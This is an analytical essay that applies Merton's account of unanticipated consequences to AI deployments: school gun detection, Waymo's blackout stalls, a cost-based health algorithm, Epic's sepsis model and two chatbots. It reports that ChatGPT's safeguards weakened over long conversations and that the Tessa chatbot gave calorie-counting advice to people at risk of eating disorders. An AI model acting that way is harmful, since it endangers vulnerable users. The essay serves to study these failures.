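# Why well-intentioned AI deployments produce harms their designers did not foresee

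## Merton's account of unanticipated consequences

An unanticipated consequence is a result that the people who chose an action did not foresee. AI deployments have such consequences even when their purpose is plainly good. On the evening of 20 October 2025, armed police handcuffed a 16-year-old at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after software that searches school camera images for guns had flagged him. He had a crisp packet, according to BBC News' *Armed police handcuff teen after AI mistakes crisp packet for gun*, and the school system's safety staff had already reviewed and cancelled the alert.

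The school system had installed the software to protect students and had assigned trained reviewers to screen its alerts so that false alarms would not reach the police. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert K. Merton gave a general account of how purposeful action can go wrong. Thinkers from Machiavelli to Adam Smith and Karl Marx had touched on the problem, but Merton complained that nobody had treated it systematically. He set out to classify the reasons people fail to foresee the consequences of their actions.

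The foresight of two parties usually matters in an AI deployment: the designer, who builds the system, and the deployer, who puts it to use in a particular setting (one body may do both). At Kenwood the designer was Omnilert, a company that sells gun detection to schools, and the deployer was Baltimore County Public Schools. Designers and deployers do not always agree about what a system is for. Gaggle makes software that monitors what students write, and one of its alerts led to a 13-year-old's arrest. The company's chief executive said that the software was meant to let adults step in before a problem reached the police, and that the school system had not used it as intended (Fortune, 2025).

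### Purposive action

Merton considered only purposive action, meaning conduct that involves motives and therefore a choice between alternatives. This excludes reflexes such as sneezing. He did not assume that people choose the best means to their ends, or that they always have a clear idea of what they want. Strictly speaking, he counted as consequences only what would not have happened without the action, though he granted that every actual outcome results from the action and its circumstances together.

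Some purposive action consists of individuals acting separately. Merton thought that formally organised action offered sociologists more, since an organisation ordinarily has to state its purpose and procedure. Most AI deployments are organised in this way, and Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) describes the procedure used there. When the software detects an object with the characteristics of a firearm, it issues an alert, which safety staff in the central office validate or cancel. Only validated alerts go to the police. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but for awareness only.

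Because the procedure is written down, an outsider can identify where events departed from it. The software issued its alert at 7:04 p.m., and the reviewers had cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal nonetheless reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because school hours were over. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

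### Ignorance and error

The most obvious reason people fail to foresee a consequence is ignorance, meaning they lack the knowledge they would need to predict it. Merton pointed out that even well-informed people have this problem, because most of what anyone knows about human conduct is statistical. They may know the range of results an act can have without knowing which one will follow this time. The Baltimore Banner reported a finding by Maryland's inspector general for education that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts sent to Baltimore County's staff since 2023 required a call to the police. Somebody who knew that figure could have predicted with confidence that there would be more needless alerts, but not which student would be involved or on which evening.

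The extreme case of this limit is what Merton called chance consequences, which result from so many interacting forces that nobody could predict them, even with the best knowledge conceivably obtainable. He suggested distinguishing these from consequences of ignorance, which people fail to foresee because they lack knowledge they could have obtained. Later readers have not always known how to apply this distinction. The sociologist Adriana Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, credits Merton with five sources of unanticipated consequences but lists six, because she counts complexity separately.

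Ignorance of consequences need not be a fault. People often have to act before they have the facts, relying on opinion and estimate. Even when there is no hurry, Merton argued, time and energy are scarce, and working out consequences is only one worthwhile use of them. He thought a society in which everybody did nothing but anticipate effects would be no more workable than one in which everybody took in laundry. But he had little patience with enthusiasts for action who used this as a reason to find out nothing. It follows that, in judging people, what they did not know matters less than how much time and energy they would have needed to learn it.

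Error differs from ignorance in that the person has relevant knowledge but still makes a mistake. Merton held that error can occur in any phase of an action. People can misjudge the present situation, draw a wrong inference from it about the future, choose the wrong course, or carry out the right course badly. He identified habit as a common cause. What worked before usually works again, so people stop deliberating about it and fail to notice when the conditions that made it work no longer hold. Another cause is examining only some of the factors that affect the outcome, for reasons ranging from simple carelessness to an obsessive refusal to consider the others.

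AI systems create a particular risk of misjudging the present situation because they generally work with a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. A camera cannot register danger, so Omnilert's software looks for shapes that resemble a firearm. The inspector general's office concluded that the position and angle of the student's hand had set off the alert. He was holding something near his hip that stuck out slightly past his fingers.

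The principal at Kenwood made a more ordinary mistake. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone screen this way could miss the cancellation message. The outcome followed from both the software's mistake, which the reviewers had already caught, and the principal's.

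### Interests, values and predictions

Merton's third factor is the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people care so much about an immediate result that they do not consider any others. One of his examples is Adam Smith's investor, who puts his capital where it earns him most and unintentionally raises the revenue of the whole society. Another is couples who practise birth control for economic reasons and so also change the ages and number of children in families, and eventually population growth.

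Merton found it ironic that wanting a result badly gives people every reason to study the situation closely, but also biases them emotionally, so that they skip the study or do it one-sidedly. Their actions may be perfectly rational for the goal they have in mind and still damage other things they value.

Recent psychology supports the observation but raises doubt about whether strong feeling is necessary. In Carnegie Mellon University's *The Consequences People Don’t See Coming (But Probably Should)*, the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer describes "consequence neglect". People can often name a plan's side effects without much trouble, but they don't try, because they are focused on the problem the plan is meant to solve. If he is right, ordinary concentration is enough to make people overlook side effects, and the staff of a well-intentioned project may do so without being reckless or especially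 fervent.

Basic values, like interest, can lead people to overlook the consequences of their actions, but for a different reason. People acting on interest look no further than the result they want, while people acting on a basic value feel bound to act and may care more about doing their duty than about what follows. Merton took his example from Max Weber's study of the Protestant ethic. Believers who worked hard and consumed little, because their faith required it, accumulated wealth, and the wealth eroded the asceticism that had produced it. Merton argued more generally that acting on a value can end up changing the value itself, because the effects spread into areas of life that people ignored when they acted.

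The last factor applies only to predictions about human beings. A prediction is self-defeating if it changes people's behaviour so that it does not come true. An astronomer who forecasts the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit, but in Merton's view Marx's forecast that wealth would become ever more concentrated and the masses ever more miserable helped to prevent its own fulfilment. Socialist agitation made workers aware of how weak each of them was when bargaining alone, so they organised to bargain together, which slowed the developments Marx had predicted. Forecasters tacitly assume that other things will stay equal, and this assumption fails once people hear the forecast and act on it. Merton devoted a 1948 essay to the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prediction.

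### Merton's cautions

Merton qualified this scheme in ways that later users tend to forget. Unforeseen consequences can be desirable, as Smith's investor shows. He also did not present the factors as mutually exclusive. In a single decision, a hurried official may be ignorant of some facts, wrong about others, and too intent on the goal to check either.

He also warned that it is hard to establish afterwards what caused what. It is hard to say, for example, how much of the growth of organised crime was due to Prohibition. The Kenwood alert is a far smaller event, with video and timestamps, yet people still disagree about its cause. A company spokesperson said that the lighting on the crisp packet and other problems with the image had made it look like a gun. The inspector general's office held that the student's hand movement triggered the alert and that the packet had nothing to do with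 it. The student is Black, and his grandfather believes that racial bias played a part. The investigators found no bias in the software's detection, but the grandfather also questioned whether the principal would have reported a white student, which concerns the principal's judgement rather than the software.

People's purposes are no easier to establish than the causes of an outcome, because people revise their purposes once they know the result. Merton's example was a rider who was thrown from his horse and explained that he was simply dismounting. Organisations are less free to do this because they have usually written down their aims beforehand, but they can still do it. After the Kenwood incident, Omnilert told BBC News that "the process functioned as intended", meaning that people had quickly verified what the software had flagged. This is a fair description of the first two minutes,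 but it leaves out the next seventeen. A designer who treats the process as ending at the cancellation will always be able to report that it worked.

Merton wrote mostly about isolated acts and said little about how acts combine into systems. The French sociologist Raymond Boudon, among others, later studied results that many people produce together. Merton also thought the evidence justified no blanket verdict for or against social planning.

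Sociologists have drawn on Merton's list ever since. Mica found that some accept it, some extend it or incorporate it into their own schemes, some apply it to a different subject, and some replace it with another author's classification. They seldom cite one another's refinements, so a basic confusion of terms went unchallenged for decades.

### Unintended but anticipated

In 1936 Merton wrote of *unanticipated* consequences. Most people now say *unintended* and treat the two words as synonyms. In 2015 Frank de Zwart, a political scientist at Leiden University, traced the change and found that Merton had contributed to it by using the words interchangeably in his later and much more widely read book, *Social Theory and Social Structure*. De Zwart used a two-by-two table to distinguish them again.

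| | Anticipated | Unanticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | The result that people aimed at | (empty) |
| Unintended | A result that people foresaw and did not want, but allowed | A result that nobody deciding on the action foresaw |

The upper right cell is empty because nobody can intend a result without having it in mind. Merton's factors explain the lower right cell, where people failed to foresee the result, but not the lower left, where they foresaw it without intending it. De Zwart argues that many consequences belong in the lower left cell. For example, a doctor who prescribes a drug does not intend the side effects, but knows about them and weighs them against the cure.

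One of de Zwart's political examples is the shortage of women caused by China's one-child policy. He cites research by the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh indicating that officials foresaw the shortage, went ahead with the policy, and stifled research and public debate on the subject. Scholars often describe the shortage as unforeseen, but de Zwart calls such results "permitted outcomes".

The distinction changes what one has to explain. If decision-makers did not foresee a harm, one has to explain why they missed it, and better information might have helped. If they did foresee it, the explanation has to cover why they went ahead. They may have thought the alternative was worse, taken a gamble, or not cared much. More information would have made no difference, and their responsibility is quite different. De Zwart also notes that the vaguer word, "unintended", suits nearly everybody, because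 decision-makers can use it to let the public suppose that a harm surprised them, and analysts can present the harm as their own discovery.

There are two complications. First, Merton offered urgency and attachment to core values as reasons why people fail to consider consequences, but de Zwart and a colleague later found that both also lead officials to accept consequences they have considered. An urgent aim therefore does not prove that anyone failed to foresee the harm. Second, the right cell depends on how one describes the harm. Baltimore County plainly anticipated false alarms, or it would not have employed reviewers. But nothing in the school system's statement suggests that anyone had considered the more specific possibility that police might come with guns drawn after a reviewer had cancelled the alarm.

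### Questions to put to a case

Merton left no procedure for deciding which factor was at work in a given case. The test that follows is based on his definitions, with de Zwart's distinction added.

1. Was the knowledge obtainable, and at what cost? If nobody could have obtained it, the consequence belongs to chance. If somebody could have, the price matters: a rehearsal in which Kenwood's staff opened a cancelled alert on their phones would have cost very little. *Lessening the unknown* (2025), an article in the journal *Evaluation*, offers evaluators of international development projects a comparable scheme, which classifies unintended consequences by how knowable they were. Anyone who asks this after the event has to allow for hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more predictable once one knows it.

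2. Did anyone hold the knowledge? One office may know what another does not. Fifteen people received the Kenwood notification, and by 7:06 p.m. the reviewers among them had settled that there was no gun, while the principal, by the principal's own account, noticed the cancellation only after speaking with the police. Where the people who made the decision held the knowledge themselves, the harm was unintended but anticipated, and one has to ask why they went ahead.

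3. Did they draw a wrong inference from what they knew? This is the question about error. A good answer names the phase in which the mistake occurred, since a proxy that misrepresents the situation calls for a different remedy from a sound procedure that staff carry out badly.

4. Did they stop inquiring because of an urgent aim or a value? Every well-intentioned deployment has a worthy aim, so the aim by itself proves nothing. What counts as evidence is some sign that people cut the inquiry short for its sake, such as a test they skipped or a warning they waved away, and that kind of evidence usually sits in internal documents and interviews.

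5. Did the system change the behaviour it relied on? Merton had in mind forecasts that the public hears about. An AI system's output need not be public to have the same effect. It is enough that the output reaches somebody who acts on it, and that the action alters the conduct the system was built to predict.

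## Ignorance: what designers did not know

Merton's category of ignorance covers three situations that need different remedies. The missing knowledge may have been hard for anyone to get before the event, it may have been easy to get but nobody looked for it, or someone other than the designers may already have had it. A power cut in San Francisco, ChatGPT's safeguards and a charity's chatbot illustrate these situations in turn, though none is a perfect example.

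### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had planned for this. Its cars treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop. A car that registers too much uncertainty sends a request to a remote worker and waits for confirmation that it may go. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explained that it had introduced these checks early on, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

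This time too many cars sent requests at once. Waymo (2026) described the sequence in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator. The first traffic lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above the usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions. The company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of those stops were unrelated to dark traffic lights, and in over 96% of all the stops the car drove on by itself.

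Even so, a stalled Waymo made an ambulance 40 minutes late, and another held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes, according to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The agency (SFMTA) identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes that many more went unrecorded.

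Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The engineering blog Surfing Complexity calls the problem saturation, which means that work arrives faster than a system can handle it. A company can rent more computing power within minutes, but it can't add trained people that quickly.

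Smaller outages gave so little warning because a backlog builds only when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute. At 90 requests a minute, waits stay short. At 120, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes to reach the front. An outage that produces 90 requests a minute therefore seems to show that the procedure works, although a load one-third larger would overwhelm it.

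Waymo called the combination of circumstances a "novel challenge". Its representatives also told a city hearing that the electricity utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Some evidence suggests that driverless fleets do produce real surprises. In its *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023), the SFMTA itself wrote that "no one anticipated" the street obstructions that followed the first commercial driverless service in the city.

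But in the same protest the agency asked the regulator to let fleets grow in steps, such as 100, 200 and then 400 cars, so that new effects would show before they became serious. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith described the conditions in December as "unusual – but still foreseeable". He made that judgment afterwards, but he and his colleague Matt Wansley had already called for emergency planning that covered overwhelmed remote assistants, which is stronger evidence that the problem was foreseeable.

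Waymo also had most of what it needed to estimate roughly when requests for help would overwhelm its remote staff. It knew the size of its fleet and remote staff, which KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) put at about 3,000 vehicles and 70 operators nationwide by March 2026. It would have had to guess how often cars would request help in a long, widespread blackout, and the guess could have been badly wrong. Waymo could therefore have foreseen that the queue might get out of hand, even though the exact point was hard to predict. After the outage, it added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The alert didn't require Waymo to predict that point or depend on anything discovered that evening.

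### Long conversations with ChatGPT

In OpenAI's case, the knowledge was easier to obtain. In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), the company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but after many messages over a long period, it may give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

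Testers could have looked for this before release by holding or simulating long conversations. OpenAI did not say in August how much of its earlier testing used short exchanges, so the view that testing centred on them is an inference, based mainly on what the company did next. It created new evaluation sets when it updated the default model in October 2025. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) lists, among OpenAI's "new evaluation methods", some that simulate extended conversations about mental health. OpenAI may have run cruder versions before, but if it had tested long conversations thoroughly, it would have had little reason to present such tests as new six months after admitting the weakness.

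A modest number of long test conversations, with somebody reading the later replies, would have been enough to discover that the safeguards weakened. Long conversations are indeed laborious to test, because they can develop in countless ways and a reply that is harmless on its own may be dangerous given what the user wrote an hour earlier. But this mostly explains why the weakness is hard to fix. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut the responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. According to The Decoder, the company put reliability in longer, more challenging conversations at over 95%. Yet in 2026 OpenAI still described recognising risk that becomes clear only over time as "a difficult, long-term challenge".

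Lawsuits over suicides allege much more than OpenAI has admitted. According to the article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, the complaint over the death of a teenager, Adam Raine, alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, six times as often as he did. Even if that count is accurate, it would not settle whether the conversations contributed to his death. When OpenAI reported on the litigation in February 2026, a court had recently brought mental health cases together in a single California proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected to file more. The company asked people to reserve judgement until the facts emerged in court.

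The safeguards could weaken in the way OpenAI described, since the company said so itself. It is less clear when OpenAI found out, because it wrote only that it had "learned over time". If internal documents showed that it knew of the weakness and left the product unchanged, ignorance would no longer be the explanation.

### A chatbot that had changed

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, funded researchers to build Tessa, a chatbot on its website meant to help prevent eating disorders. The researchers gave Tessa a fixed set of prewritten responses because they were well aware that "A.I. isn't ready for this population", as the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft told reporters for Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). They had also tested Tessa in a clinical trial and considered it effective, according to a news report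 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms. NEDA launched Tessa in February 2022 for people at risk of an eating disorder, but not for those it judged to already have one.

The company Cass operated Tessa free of charge. Later in 2022, in what its founder, Michiel Rauws, called a "systems upgrade", Cass added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so Tessa could now compose replies that no clinician had written. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder, tried the chatbot after hearing that NEDA was closing its helpline. It gave her weight-loss advice, including counting calories. She published the exchange, and NEDA announced on 30 May that it was taking Tessa down. NEDA said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2023) that the "current version" may have given harmful information.

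NEDA and Cass disagree about who knew what. Rauws says that NEDA's contract covered the change. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, says that Cass never told the charity about it and that the charity would not have approved. She first told HuffPost that Tessa had been "attacked" and had somehow gone off its "pre-approved programmed responses" (the article is reproduced in the AI Incident Database). This is at least consistent with her account, since someone who believed that Tessa still had only prewritten replies would naturally suspect an attack.

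NEDA did know that something was wrong. In October 2022 it passed on screenshots from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders organisation, in which Tessa urged her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. The wording soon disappeared. Rauws says that it came from the prewritten script, not from generative AI, while Fitzsimmons-Craft says that her team never wrote it. If she is right, somebody had altered Tessa since the trial, and the complaint gave NEDA a reason to ask what software it was now offering. Rauws also says that early in 2023 NEDA reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature. Thompson says she does not know which incident he means.

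The relevant knowledge therefore existed well before May 2023, but it was divided. Cass knew that Tessa could generate new answers, the researchers knew why that was dangerous, and NEDA knew that at least one user had complained. This separation mattered even though Cass took precautions. Rauws said that the feature drew only on authoritative sources and that its answers carried disclaimers. Doctors acknowledged in The Wall Street Journal's account, also in the AI Incident Database, that some of the advice could be generally safe for people who needed to lose weight for their health. That advice was not safe for somebody with anorexia. Cass needed to describe the upgrade to Tessa's designers and ask whether they objected, since more research into weight loss would not have helped.

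### What finding out costs

Merton defends ignorance on the grounds that foresight takes resources, but the amount varies widely. Cass could have asked the designers by email. Running hundreds of long test conversations takes more, and rehearsing a citywide blackout with a full fleet takes a great deal. A worked example shows when Merton's defence holds and for whom.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new system contains a hidden hazard, which would cost 100 million dollars if it went unnoticed. A pilot, meaning a limited trial before full launch, costs 2 million and detects the hazard 60% of the time when it is there. The expected saving is:

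5% × 60% × 100 million = 3 million

The pilot costs 2 million, so society gains 1 million on average. But if the deployer bears only 30% of the harm and others bear the rest, the pilot saves the deployer an expected 0.9 million, less than half its cost. A deployer that considers only its own finances will therefore skip the pilot. The pilot pays for itself only if the deployer bears more than two-thirds of the harm.

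A deployer in this position is not necessarily careless and may have calculated correctly, but the burden can still fall on others, as it did in the San Francisco outage. Ambulance crews, bus passengers and emergency dispatchers all lost time. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo's line, most of it on hold. Smith argues that first responders are "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of driverless vehicles. Rules can shift some of this burden back to operators. A California law required them to staff a phone line by July 2026 on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

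The example assumes that the deployer can fix whatever the pilot finds at no further cost, that the pilot harms nobody and raises no false alarms, and that delaying the launch has no drawbacks. The last assumption matters for a beneficial system, because the people it would help have to wait. The example also treats a 5% chance of losing 100 million as equivalent to a certain loss of 5 million, although a small charity might not survive the larger loss.

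The result also depends on how reliably the pilot detects the hazard. If it did so only 10% of the time, the expected saving would fall to 0.5 million, and the pilot would not be worth its cost even to society as a whole. A trial with a few dozen robotaxis might well be that unlikely to reveal a queue that becomes unmanageable only with hundreds of cars. A simulation or a gradual expansion makes more sense than a small pilot for such a hazard.

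The hardest assumption to satisfy is that anyone knows the chance of a hazard is 5%. A deployer cannot easily put a probability on a hazard it has not thought of, and because studying the probability also costs money, it eventually has to guess. The calculation is still useful because it can show how likely a hazard must be for the pilot to be worthwhile. With the other figures unchanged, the pilot benefits society if the chance is above about 3.3%, but it benefits a deployer that bears 30% of the harm only if the chance is above about 11%. For any guess between those two figures, the pilot is in the public's interest but not the deployer's.

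### Whether ignorance explains anything

Merton pointed out that his own category of ignorance can be circular. If having enough knowledge means having enough to foresee the result, then anyone who did not foresee it lacked enough knowledge by definition. Every surprise then counts as a case of ignorance, and calling it that only restates that it was a surprise.

The objection holds when an explanation only cites ignorance, but not when it names the missing fact, shows from evidence other than the outcome that the decision-maker lacked it, and gives a reason to think that knowing it would have changed the decision. Such an explanation can turn out to be false, and in these cases parts of it do.

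On 8 June 2025, six months before the power cut, San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times during another emergency and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting effective help. The SFMTA reports that Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. By December, Waymo had good reason to know that first responders could fail to get through, though it may not have known how many requests its cars would generate in a large blackout. Ignorance may therefore explain why the cars stood still, but it explains much less well why the city could not reach anyone to move them.

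The evidence is consistent with NEDA's claim that it did not know Tessa had become generative, but not with any claim that the charity had no warning of unsuitable answers. Dated internal records of what OpenAI's staff had tested and found would settle what that company knew.

Such records are especially important because organisations have an interest in claiming ignorance. The phrases "novel challenge", "attacked" and "learned over time" all came from organisations explaining harms that others held them responsible for. These phrases may be honest, but a statement made after a harm is weak evidence of what someone knew before it. Earlier complaints, test plans and warnings from outsiders are better evidence, and can show that an organisation knew more than it later said. It is harder to prove that an organisation knew nothing, because its files may contain no warnings either because there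 were none or because nobody wrote them down.

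## Error: wrong measures and assumptions carried into new settings

Designers can get the problem wrong in two ways before anyone uses the system. They can choose a proxy that measures the wrong thing, or assume out of habit that what worked before will work again. An algorithm for finding patients who need extra care is a well-documented case of a bad proxy, and a model for predicting sepsis involved both errors.

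### Cost in place of need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who should benefit most. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one such algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Unlike most outside researchers, they had the algorithm's inputs and scores, the quantity its developer had trained it to predict, and the patients' later medical records.

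The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm calculated each patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race as an input. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for consideration, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th.

Yet at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

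This happened because the developer had trained the algorithm to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year, and health systems used that prediction as a proxy for need. Sicker people generally cost more, but among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers considered other explanations, including difficulties with transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

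A simplified example shows how lower spending turns into a higher bar. Suppose that spending rises in proportion to illness, at $1,000 per unit of illness in one group but only $700 in another. Two patients get the same score when their predicted spending is the same:

1,000 × illness in the first group = 700 × illness in the second group

The patient in the second group must therefore be 1,000 ÷ 700, or about 1.43, times as ill. Better prediction would not close this gap, because a perfect forecast of spending would reproduce it. Under the same assumption, the 26.3% difference at the real threshold implies spending about 79% as much on equally ill Black patients. This is only a rough guide, since real spending does not rise in strict proportion to the number of conditions.

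A common test for bias, which compares a model's predictions with actual outcomes for each group, would have missed the problem because the model predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of proxy obscured it.

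Obermeyer's team estimated the effect on enrolment by simulating a correction. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure is a benchmark rather than a forecast, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, information no algorithm has in advance. The team also trained three models that differed only in what they predicted, and those results better indicate what a developer could achieve.

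| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all spending | Top 3%'s share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Even on financial grounds, avoidable spending looks like a better target than total spending, because the programmes work mostly by preventing medical crises and they raise spending on primary care. A health system that mainly wants to save money might still defend the original choice because predicting illness captures less of the spending, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to judge the ten most widely used algorithms.

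When the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers continued to work with the developer, unpaid, on changes to a later version.

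The developer's replication is good evidence that it could have found the error itself. The algorithm already used diagnosis codes, so counts of illness were available from the start, and hospitals had patients' self-reported race. Researchers had also known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients with the same needs. If the developers knew this too, they made an error; otherwise, Merton would call the cause ignorance. Either way, it would have taken little effort to make the necessary comparison of patients' illness, rather than their cost, at the same score.

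### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Epic had built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

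In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their institution. They measured its accuracy by the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

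Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. The model missed 1,709 of them (67%) at an alert threshold that Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes as within Epic's recommended range. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the correctly flagged patients without needing the alert.

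A proxy again caused part of the problem. Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Epic in effect trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Singh did not think Epic's own analysis was wrong; the two sides defined sepsis differently.

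Later work supported his explanation. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) quotes researchers who suspected that some of the model's input data encoded what clinicians already believed. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than chance, when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began.

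The other mistake was assuming that a model built at three health systems would work at hundreds of hospitals. A study of nine hospitals, described in University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled data on 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. Heterogeneity was 99.7%, meaning that almost none of the variation between hospitals was due to chance.

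The alerts may have helped patients despite the model's low accuracy. One hospital study found that the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after alerts based on the model began. But Dutta and colleagues consider that result prone to bias, partly because a campaign against sepsis leads staff to record milder cases, which makes the death rate look better.

Epic and the hospitals could each have detected a different part of the error. Before the release, Epic could have checked the model's predictions against a clinical definition of sepsis that an international panel had published in 2016. It could also have excluded predictions made after treatment began. Epic could not have learned from three health systems how the model would perform at all the others, but each hospital could have run the model on its own patients before showing staff any alerts.

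### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, months before the Michigan results appeared, and released it in 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can retrain the new model on their own records, whereas the first version applied the same formula everywhere. These changes address the proxy and the assumption about new settings.

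The updates to the sepsis model appear to have helped. In a 2025 evaluation in the emergency department of a hospital serving many poor patients, the new version had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, covered 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems that had retrained the model locally. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients.

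Staff at these hospitals were already acting on the alerts, which can change the model's measured accuracy. Dutta's team avoided this problem at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States, by running a retrained version for almost six months without showing anyone the scores. Across 198,494 encounters, its AUROC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used in training, and 0.94 and 0.85 under two other official definitions. The model's measured accuracy therefore still depends on which definition is used.

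False alarms remain common. Dutta and colleagues' version flagged 21% of encounters at the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, and about one in nine of the flagged encounters involved sepsis.

The burden of false alerts looks heavier still when researchers judge each prediction separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the version of the model without local retraining in two ways, using 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system around Boston. Judged by each patient's highest relevant score, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and produced six false alerts for every true one. Judged by whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction, it had an AUROC of 0.62 and produced 24 false alerts for every true one. The first method makes the model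 look better because it discards many false alarms raised in patients who develop sepsis later. The second is closer to what a nurse on the ward would see, though its results depend on the time window the researchers choose.

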